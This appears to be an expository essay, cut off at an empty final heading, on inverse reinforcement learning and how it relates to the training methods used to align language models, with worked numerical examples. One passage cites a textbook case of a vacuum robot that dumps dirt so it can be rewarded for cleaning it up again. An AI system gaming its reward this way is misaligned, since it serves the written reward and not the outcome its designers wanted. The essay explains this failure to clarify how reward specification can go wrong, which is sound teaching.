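# The Role of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contemporary AI Alignment

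## What inverse reinforcement learning is and how language models are aligned

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Given a record of what an agent did, an IRL method looks for a reward function (a rule for scoring states and actions) that would explain the behaviour. IRL was once a leading proposal for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The developers of today's language models usually describe their training in other terms, mainly supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The question is whether IRL nonetheless plays a part in aligning these systems, and whether it could play a larger one.

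### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

A driver commuting across a city is in some state at each junction (her position, the traffic, the time) and chooses an action (left, right, or straight on). Her policy is the rule she uses to choose, and it may be probabilistic. A reward function scores what happens, for example by subtracting one point for every minute on the road and more for a toll. A recording of her trip is a demonstration. A passenger's judgment that Tuesday's route was better than Wednesday's is a comparison, which the passenger can make without knowing how to drive.

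Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a reward function and finds, largely by trial and error, a policy that earns a high total reward. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent seeks a policy that maximises the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) and so on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the agent observes only immediate rewards, while the worth of a state depends on everything that follows it. For example, a slow turn towards the motorway may add a minute to a drive at first but save ten minutes later.

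RL works best when the reward is clear. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs trained only on that reward, by playing against themselves, have surpassed the best human players.

IRL works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body, an observer must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Russell and Andrew Ng, gave the problem its standard mathematical form, which is to extract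 a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They hoped to use IRL to find out what reward a person or animal is pursuing, and to help a machine acquire a skill by watching someone who has it.

Suppose the commuter regularly drives eight minutes longer to avoid the toll, but pays it when the detour would take fifteen. A reward function consistent with both habits must make the toll at least as bad as eight extra minutes of driving and no worse than fifteen. Observing more trips would narrow this range but would not determine the reward completely. Doubling every reward leaves her choices the same, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all routes equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue from the start. IRL algorithms differ largely in how they choose among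 the rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

Imitation learning, a separate field, trains a machine to copy the driver without a reward function. Ng and Russell, quoted by Rawat and Rust, argued for inferring the reward function because it is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy it produces. It may also generalise better to new situations. If a bridge closes, a memorised sequence of turns is useless, but the driver's trade-off between minutes and tolls still applies, and RL can use it to find a new route.

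Economists also distinguish summarising behaviour from recovering the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust give the example of the Danish tax on new cars. The tax had long been among the highest in the world and had varied little, so past data alone could hardly show what a cut would do. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated their behaviour under others. The simulation can be no more accurate than the estimated preferences, and the same limit applies to a machine that acts on an inferred reward.

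IRL has also worked at scale outside the laboratory. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in global route quality. This is good evidence that IRL can handle very large data sets, but it is less informative about language, because a road network offers few choices at each junction and a navigation service can record where people actually went.

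### Why alignment researchers took it up

People find it hard to write down what they want, even for simple tasks, but they often show it in what they do. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates this with driving. A good driver balances speed, following distance, the number of lane changes and other considerations. Few good drivers could state exactly how they trade one for another, but they can all demonstrate it by driving. Paul Christiano and colleagues later remarked that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

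A hand-written reward function can also be wrong in ways its author did not foresee. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, because the programmer wanted a clean floor but rewarded the act of cleaning. If a machine could instead infer the aim from watching people keep house, nobody would have to specify the reward correctly by hand. LessWrong's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an entry on a forum where much alignment research appears, reflects this hope in presenting IRL as a potential way to align AI systems with human values. Russell later built a wider programme around machines that are uncertain about what people want.

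Researchers within the alignment field also raised doubts about IRL. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, treated IRL as a form of reward modelling in which the feedback consists of behaviour, and named two shortcomings. First, behaviour alone does not single out a reward function. Second, IRL assumes that people act to get what they want directly, even when acting is a poor way to communicate. For example, someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can tell a robot so in one sentence, which is much less work than making the coffee herself at eight for several days so that the robot can infer it.

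The second objection matters more for what came next. It concerns only the kind of evidence used, not the aim of learning a reward from people. Describing or judging behavior can take people less effort than demonstrating it, and the methods developers later used for language models rely heavily on people's judgments.

### The standard training pipeline

A language model is a policy in the sense given above. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. For example, if the state is "The color of the sky" and the action is "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". This process lacks only a reward. A conversation has no built-in signal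 of success, and qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to express as a formula, so developers have to obtain the reward, or a substitute for it, from data.

Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical tutorial, reports that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens and has a vocabulary of 128,000 distinct tokens. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so lowering it makes the model assign more probability to what people wrote. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant, because the likeliest continuation of a question on the internet may be another question.

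Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. In Zeng and colleagues' example, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment, and the demonstration is a polite reply that acknowledges the delay, explains it and gives a new date. An expert writes these responses, though the "expert" is sometimes a larger, already aligned model. SFT minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the expert's responses and the model's, without using a separate reward function. Zeng and colleagues describe SFT as closely related to behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning.

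The next stage supplies one. Developers collect comparisons: two responses to the same prompt, with a person's verdict on which is better. For the student's question the rejected response might be a suggestion to say that he was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, then learns to predict the verdicts. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

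P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a score has no meaning on its own.

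Finally the developers train the language model by RL against the reward model. The model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, normally the one that SFT produced. The penalty keeps the policy from wandering into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. In theory the best policy has a simple form:

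π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the reference model, and Z(x) a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and one scores β points higher, the best policy makes that one about 2.7 times as likely as the other. There are far too many possible responses to compute Z(x), so developers approach the best policy step by step with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training the reward model and then running RL with it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

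Zeng and colleagues report the common observation that models trained with SFT alone do worse than models that go on to RLHF. They attribute this partly to exploration, because RL lets the model find good responses that no demonstrator wrote. Comparisons are also typically cheaper to obtain than demonstrations. But RLHF has weaknesses. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the labellers come from a narrow population, whose preferences are then applied to everyone, and that scores on some benchmarks fall after the training. Mixing pre-training updates into the preference training reduced these drops but did not eliminate them.

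### Other routes to a training signal

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. In the formula for the best policy, Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in log(π/π_ref). Developers put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without an RL loop. *Large Language Models* adds that DPO does not require generating new responses during fine-tuning.

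Training on written principles reduces the number of human judgments needed. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses using a list of principles. A model then compares responses according to those principles, and the reward model learns from the comparisons. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in late 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Both methods depend on people putting their principles or rules into writing, which the case for IRL assumed to be hard.

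Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used where a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm common in this area, samples several answers to one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Sun and van der Schaar cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to show how far RL can improve mathematical reasoning, but note that most tasks have no such rule-based reward.

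None of these stages is called IRL, but the reward model in RLHF is a reward function that developers infer from human choices. The vocabulary is unsettled even in Sun and van der Schaar's work. They review the whole field "through the lens of inverse reinforcement learning", but when they sort problems by the data available, they put RLHF and DPO under preference-based RL and list IRL separately, as the case where the reward comes from a record of behaviour.

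Whether current systems use IRL therefore depends on how it is defined. A broad definition covers the training of most chat models, while a strict one requires an explicit step that the usual pipeline lacks. Developers already have demonstrations and train models to imitate them, so fitting a reward to the same data is worthwhile only if it brings a benefit that justifies the extra computation. An outsider may also not be able to tell whether a developer has adopted IRL, because developers decide how much of their training to describe publicly.

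## How a reward is computed from behaviour

Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing among the rewards that fit a record of behaviour, usually because an earlier rule failed on realistic data.

A single repeated choice is enough to show how the rules differ. Suppose an expert answers the same question many times, giving answer A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. The task is to work out how much the expert values each answer.

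### Requiring optimal behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* requires that, in every state, the expert's action lead to at least as much total reward as any other action would. The total is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states that follow, so each comparison with another action gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A problem with 100 states and four actions in each has 300 inequalities. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints, can handle far more.

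Many rewards still satisfy the inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the expert's action beat the second-best action by a wide margin. For example, the commuter's two habits fit any toll penalty equivalent to between 8 and 15 minutes of driving. Maximising the smaller of the two margins gives a penalty of 11.5 minutes, although her habits fit a penalty of 9 minutes equally well.

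Mario Martin lists further problems in his lecture slides on IRL. The method assumes that the expert is optimal, and observers usually see only samples of the expert's behaviour, not the whole policy. In the example of the three answers, an optimal expert would give B or C only if it were exactly as good as A. If the assumption of optimality is applied strictly, all three must therefore receive the same reward, even though the expert chose A seven times as often as C.

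### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the expert's true reward and tried to match the expert's performance. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w gives their weights. In their driving experiment the features recorded which lane the car was in and how close the nearest car in that lane was. The feature counts of a policy π are the discounted totals that it accumulates on average:

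μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), where w is the vector of weights and μ(π) is the vector of the policy's expected feature counts. A learner whose feature counts equal the expert's therefore has the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. If the two sets of counts are a distance ε apart, the expected rewards differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less.

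The algorithm approaches the expert's counts in rounds:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and measure its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than ε.
4. Otherwise, use RL to find the best policy for those weights, measure its counts, and return to step 2.

The result is a list of policies. A designer can inspect them and pick one, or draw one at random at the start of each run so that the average counts come close to the expert's.

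Abbeel and Ng tested this in a simulator by driving for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, the algorithm's policy qualitatively resembled the demonstration for every style. The nasty driver's collision count was 0.117 and the learned policy's was 0.133. The learned weights were less reliable. The nasty driver never left the road on either side, yet the weights penalised driving off the left side about twenty times as heavily as driving off the right. Abbeel and Ng reported that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but their theory guarantees only the policy's performance.

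Matching is also ambiguous, because different policies can match the expert equally well. Suppose the only recorded feature of the three answers is politeness, and A and B are polite while C is not. The expert is polite 90 per cent of the time. A policy that gives A 90 per cent of the time and C the rest matches this exactly, but so does one that gives B instead of A. The method provides no principled way to choose between them.

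### The maximum-entropy rule

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that match the expert's feature counts. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its possibilities. They chose the highest because it adds no preference that the features do not call for. In the politeness example, this distribution gives A and B 45 per cent each and C 10 per cent.

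For a deterministic environment, where each action has a certain result, the rule leads to a simple formula. If τ is a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions), f(τ) its feature counts and θ the weights, then

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where θ · f(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The expert no longer has to be optimal. Mistakes are possible, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

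The weights can now be fitted by maximum likelihood, that is, by making the observed behaviour as probable as possible. For m demonstrations τ₁ to τₘ, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ θ · f(τᵢ) − ln Z(θ).

To improve the weights, an algorithm needs the gradient of L, which gives the direction in which L rises fastest. The gradient of the first term is the expert's average feature counts. The gradient of ln Z(θ) is the average feature counts under the model's own distribution, because each trajectory enters Z in proportion to its probability. Therefore

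gradient of L = (expert's average features) − (model's average features).

If the expert is polite more often than the model, the weight on politeness goes up. The weights stop changing when the model's average feature values match the expert's, which is again Abbeel and Ng's condition. In a deterministic environment, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so gradient ascent with small steps leads to the best fit.

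Now let each answer have its own reward, so that the features simply record which answer the expert gave. With all three rewards at zero, the model gives each answer a third of the time. The gradient is 0.70 − 0.33 = +0.37 for A, 0.20 − 0.33 = −0.13 for B and 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23 for C. The algorithm raises the reward of A and lowers the others until the model also chooses 70, 20 and 10 per cent. At that point

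r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.70/0.20) = ln 3.5 = 1.25, and r(B) − r(C) = ln(0.20/0.10) = ln 2 = 0.69.

Setting r(C) to zero gives the three actions rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are about 7, 2 and 1, which match the proportions in which the expert chooses the actions. Adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies every exponential by the same number, so the proportions stay the same. Fixing the reward of one reference action, here C, makes the solution unique, as Zeng and colleagues note for rewards fitted to comparisons.

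The inferred rewards also depend on how the expert is assumed to choose. For language models, Zeng and colleagues assume that the expert chooses in proportion to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), the formula for the best policy in RLHF. Suppose the reference model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, and β is 1. The reward gap between A and B shrinks to ln 1.75 = 0.56, because the reference model explains part of A's lead over B. The gap between B and C stays at 0.69. Doubling β would double both gaps, even though the expert's behaviour is the same.

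If an expert always gave answer A, no finite reward would fit best, because widening the gap between A's reward and the rest would always make the data more probable. This matters for language models because their demonstration sets often contain only one response per prompt. A reward fitted to such data depends on how the reward model generalises across prompts and on any limit developers place on the size of the reward.

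### From single choices to long sequences

Earlier probabilistic methods applied an exponential rule separately at each step. Ziebart and colleagues showed the problem with this using an example of three equally good routes to a destination. One route follows its own road from the start, while the other two share a road at first and divide later. A rule that compares only the best outcome of each first turn gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy distribution compares whole routes, so it gives each a probability of one third.

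"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The map had more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips that the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. A model that always chose the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent. The best step-by-step model reached 77.7 per cent, so the gain over it was small, though statistically significant.

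The gradient requires the model's average features over every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. On a map, many routes pass through the same junction, so Ziebart and colleagues don't need to list them one by one. They work backwards from the destination and compute, for each junction, a single number that sums up all the routes from there to the destination. They then use these numbers in a forward pass to compute the expected traffic on each road.

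This shortcut does not work for text, because the state is the whole text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 16 billion possible two-token responses. A developer therefore has to estimate the model's average features over full responses by generating a sample of them.

### Using a discriminator as the reward

The methods so far rely on features that a person chose in advance, and many of them solve an RL problem each time the reward changes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out to obtain the policy directly, as though RL had followed IRL, without carrying out the two in turn. They drew on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from real data. In their method, known as GAIL, the policy produces behaviour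 and a discriminator compares it with the demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing* (2022) sets GAIL out as a loop:

1. Sample behaviour from the current policy.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these samples from the expert's demonstrations.
3. Use the discriminator's score as the reward for the sampled behaviour.
4. Update the policy by RL to earn more of that reward.
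5. Repeat until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the discriminator's output D is the probability that an example came from the policy, and the reward is −ln D. Behaviour that looks like the expert's gets a low D and therefore a high reward. The objective in *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) also includes an entropy term, which rewards the policy for varied behaviour.

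For each of the three answers, a perfect discriminator would set D to the policy's probability of giving that answer divided by the sum of the policy's and the expert's probabilities. The table below shows how the rewards change as the policy goes from giving each answer a third of the time to matching the expert. The last column shows the rewards under adversarial IRL, a later method.

| Answer | Expert's choices | GAIL reward at the start | GAIL reward at the end | Adversarial IRL score f |
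|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1.13 | 0.69 | −0.36 |
| B | 20% | 0.47 | 0.69 | −1.61 |
| C | 10% | 0.26 | 0.69 | −2.30 |

Answer A has the highest reward at the start, so the policy gives it more often. The updates have to be small. If the policy switched to giving A every time, the discriminator would learn that B and C could come only from the expert, and their rewards would rise sharply. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 for every answer, and all three get a reward of ln 2, or 0.69. GAIL therefore produces a good policy, but its final reward no longer favours A over C, so that reward would be useless for training another model.

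Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), keeps the loop and changes the form of the discriminator. Its output is now the probability that an example came from the expert:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)).

Here s′ is the next state and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of the action, which the developer can calculate. Since the formula already contains this probability, the learned score f does not have to change as the policy improves. The reward for the RL step is ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f − ln π(a|s). In the example, f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability when the discriminator is perfect, as the last column shows. The gaps are 1.25 and 0.69, the same as under maximum entropy, and they remain after training ends.

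In longer tasks, an action may have a high f only because it leads to a promising state, like the slow turn towards the motorway. Adversarial IRL therefore splits the score into f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), where h is meant to capture how promising each state is, leaving g as the reward. This matters when conditions change. If the motorway closes, a reward that still credits the turn will favour an action that no longer helps.

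How reusable g is depends on the problem. *oIRL* (2020) says that rewards learned by IRL are generally "heavily entangled" with the environment in which the expert acted, and that adversarial methods have had only some success in separating the two. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adversarial IRL identifies the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state and the developer restricts g to depend only on the state too. This restriction would do little for text, where the state already contains every token chosen so far. Sun and van der Schaar's table of problem settings makes the same distinction between the two methods, listing GAIL under imitation, without a learned reward, and adversarial IRL under IRL, with one.

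### Avoiding the alternation

Training two networks against each other is difficult because each keeps changing the other's task. In 2021, Divyansh Garg and colleagues proposed inverse soft Q-learning, which replaces this adversarial training with a single optimisation. This is possible because one function can determine both the policy and the reward.

That function is the soft Q-function, Q(s, a), which gives the value of taking action a in state s and then following the maximum-entropy policy. For a deterministic environment, three equations define it:

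Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′),

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

V(s) is the soft value of a state. It plays the same part as the number that Ziebart and colleagues compute for each junction, on a logarithmic scale. Ordinary RL starts from r and works out Q. Inverse soft Q-learning learns Q from the demonstrations and rearranges the equation at the top to obtain the reward:

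r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

For the three answers, Q-values of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give V = ln 10 = 2.30, so the policy chooses A with probability exp(1.95 − 2.30), or 70 per cent. The rewards equal the Q-values because there is only one step, and so no later state's value to subtract.

Training raises the total reward that Q implies for the expert's steps and lowers V in the starting state, which measures how well the best policy could do under the same reward. An algorithm can compute both from the demonstrations. The method needs no discriminator or separate RL stage, because Q directly determines the policy. It suits language models, which already score every token in the vocabulary at each step, so the sum in V runs over tokens rather than whole responses.

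The method also needs a penalty on large implied rewards. With neither this penalty nor discounting, the V terms for successive states cancel along each demonstration, and the objective reduces to the sum of ln π(a|s) over the expert's tokens. Maximising that sum is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so any difference from fine-tuning comes from the penalty and the discounting. The method does produce an explicit reward for each token, but that reward is still tied to the environment of the demonstrations.

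### What the search costs

Most of the computation in IRL goes into testing each candidate reward by finding the behaviour it would produce. Abbeel and Ng's method solves an RL problem in every round, so their driving experiment had to solve 30 for each driving style. Robert Schapire and colleagues later recast the task as a single linear program, which ran up to a hundred times faster than existing methods. But such a program needs a list of all the states, which is infeasible for text.

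Zeng and colleagues formulate IRL for language models as two nested problems. The outer problem adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations likely, and the inner one finds the best policy for that reward. Solving the problems as written would require a complete RL run for every small change to the reward, so they describe a method that takes less compute by alternating between reward and policy updates. A reward update raises the score of a demonstration relative to a response from the current policy, much as RLHF does with a preferred and a rejected response. An RL update then improves the policy. The method's solution approaches that of the nested problem as the number of demonstrations grows.

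Even the alternating scheme takes far more computation and memory than supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a 500-token demonstration scores all the tokens in one pass through the network, whereas generating a response of that length takes 500 sequential steps. The developer also has to keep a reward model in memory alongside the policy and the reference model, and PPO, the usual RL algorithm, adds another network to estimate how promising a partial response is. Sun and van der Schaar describe the computation required for RL on language models as prohibitive for open-source development.

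The extra work is smaller for a developer who already uses RLHF, because RLHF also involves generating responses and running RL. Standard RLHF fits the reward model once, to a fixed set of comparisons, but an adversarial or alternating method has to keep retraining it because the policy's latest responses serve as the examples of what the expert would not write. Developers can also train a language policy without the physical machine or simulator that robotics requires.

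Inverse soft Q-learning can learn from the demonstrations alone, without generating responses, and then needs an amount of compute much closer to that of fine-tuning. However, this gives up one of the main benefits of training a policy on its own responses, which is that the reward can correct mistakes that no expert made. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a policy that learns only from recorded behaviour cannot explore alternatives outside the demonstrations, and so may be unable to improve on them.

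## Whether RLHF and supervised fine-tuning count as inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers use the term "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) broadly for any inference of a reward from human choices, including a labeller's choice between two responses, and narrowly for the inference of an explicit reward function from demonstrated behaviour. RLHF is IRL only in the broad sense. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is harder to classify, because it learns from demonstrations but produces a policy without an explicit reward function.

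### Comparisons as choices

The argument for the broad reading has three premises: a comparison is a choice, choices reveal what the chooser values, and the formula that developers use to fit reward models is a special case of the maximum-entropy rule in IRL. If all three are true, fitting a reward model to comparisons is the same kind of inference as fitting a reward to demonstrations, with fewer options per choice.

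The mathematical premise is the easiest to check. Under the maximum-entropy rule, the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If A and B are the only possible responses, then

P(A) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp r(A) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is σ(r(A) − r(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model that developers fit to comparisons in RLHF.

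The rewards inferred from the expert who gave answers A, B and C 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time were 1.95, 0.69 and 0. These rewards predict that A beats B in 78 per cent of comparisons, A beats C in 87.5 per cent and B beats C in 67 per cent. Of the times the expert gave either A or B, 78 per cent were also A. Conversely, a reward model fitted to a labeller's verdicts with these frequencies would recover the same gaps between the rewards.

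Zeng and colleagues link RLHF to IRL through the formula for the best policy in RLHF. Under that formula, the ratio of two responses' probabilities does not depend on which other responses are available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They conclude that RLHF's reward modelling is the special case of IRL in which only two actions are possible. The match with Bradley–Terry also requires a uniform reference model, which assigns all responses the same probability. With the uneven reference model from the earlier example, the inferred gap between A and B is only 0.56, and Bradley–Terry predicts that A wins 64 per cent of comparisons, not 78.

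Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, developed a more general version of the argument for robots. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options. Each option corresponds to something the robot might do, and the probability that a person chooses it rises exponentially with its reward. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories the person sees, and in a demonstration they are all the trajectories the person could have shown. The same rule applies to switching a robot off, where the alternative is to let it carry on, and to shoes lined up neatly at an entrance, because someone chose to put effort into arranging them.

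Their formula has a parameter for how consistently a person chooses the better option, and it can differ between kinds of feedback. The prediction of 78 per cent assumes that people are as consistent when they judge answers as when they write them. If the labeller's parameter were twice the writer's, A would beat B 92 per cent of the time. Whether one reward can explain both data sets is therefore partly an empirical question.

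The premise that choices reveal a reward is weaker when the choices come from many people. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three labellers rank three answers from best to worst. One ranks them 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. A reward function could represent any one of these rankings. In the pooled data, however, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each two-thirds of the time. No single set of scores can produce this cycle. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons would still return scores, but they would not describe any labeller's preferences.

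Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by training a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, without scoring either one. The language model then learns a policy that no other policy beats under those predictions. Zeng and colleagues report that, on a summarisation task, a model aligned with one version of this method won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against the same model aligned with RLHF. The method infers preferences but no reward function, so it doesn't count as inverse reinforcement learning even on the broad reading.

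RLHF also does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order for tasks such as picking the best of several. A simple classifier trained to label preferred responses as good and rejected ones as bad can also do this, and it often works better when the labels are noisy. Using such a classifier still means inferring a reward from human choices. The broad reading therefore depends mainly on the claim about choices, and the formula is supporting evidence.

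Researchers who accept the shared mathematics can still disagree about what to call it. Sun and van der Schaar state that both RLHF and DPO "can be viewed as IRL methods" because they infer preferences or objectives from human feedback. Jeon and colleagues use "reward learning" as the general term and "inverse reinforcement learning" for learning from demonstrations. Counting any reward inferred from a human choice as IRL is coherent, but it makes the category very large. It would include, for example, a robot that infers a reward from someone pressing its off switch.

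### Judging and demonstrating

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the papers on which RLHF is based, contains the best-known statement of how RLHF differs from IRL. It notes that a developer who has demonstrations can use IRL to extract a reward function, but that this is not directly applicable to behaviour that people find difficult to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. The paper's method needs only a person who can recognise the behaviour. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to choose the better one. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

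The argument for the narrow reading is that IRL originally aimed to explain an agent's behaviour by the goal it is pursuing. The contractor who compares two clips is not pursuing the goal of a backflip. Applying IRL strictly to her behaviour might yield a reward that describes what she gets from labelling, such as pay or an early finish. RLHF instead assumes that she honestly reports which clip is better, and assigns the reward to the clips.

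If this argument requires people to be pursuing their own goals, it excludes too much, because it would rule out most demonstration data for language models along with the comparisons. The expert who drafts, as training data, a polite email to a professor about a late assignment has no late assignment herself. She is following instructions, as the labeller is, and a reward inferred from her work could just as easily reflect her pay.

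A more defensible version of the narrow reading concerns what the person produces. A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour, while a comparison is a judgement of behaviour, usually the model's. This difference affects what a developer can learn. Labellers cannot choose a good answer that the model never proposes, whereas an expert can write one. But labellers can reward a robot's backflip even if none of them could have controlled the robot well enough to produce it.

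Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference in information between comparisons and demonstrations with a small grid world where a robot has to reach a goal and a rug lies on the way. The unknown reward has three weights, for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, that comparison rules out every reward that favours walking on the rug. It doesn't narrow down the weight on reaching the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out rewards that make the goal undesirable, because the person could have shown a path that stopped elsewhere.

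That extra information depends on an assumption about which options the person considered. The developer knows which options a labeller compared but has to guess which ones a demonstrator considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. For example, an expert may never give a fourth answer, D, because she has not thought of it. Maximum-entropy IRL would treat its absence as evidence of low reward. A labeller who saw A and D side by side could correct the mistake.

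Demonstrations and comparisons can therefore complement each other. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which feedback to ask for, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later, as it refined its estimate. Language-model developers also use demonstrations before comparisons, but they usually train the policy directly on the demonstrations and fit the reward only to the comparisons.

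Christiano and colleagues also modified the pure choice rule. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that a labeller answers at random, because people make some errors however large the difference in quality. With this adjustment, A beats B 75 per cent of the time in the running example, and no answer can win more than 95 per cent of its comparisons.

Yet in the same paper, Christiano and colleagues write that their work could be seen as an instance of cooperative IRL, a relative of IRL in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward. In their version, the person can take part only by stating preferences. Supporters of the narrow reading can therefore cite the paper's contrast between demonstrating and recognising, while supporters of the broad reading can cite its account of what the machine infers.

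### Why SFT can look like IRL

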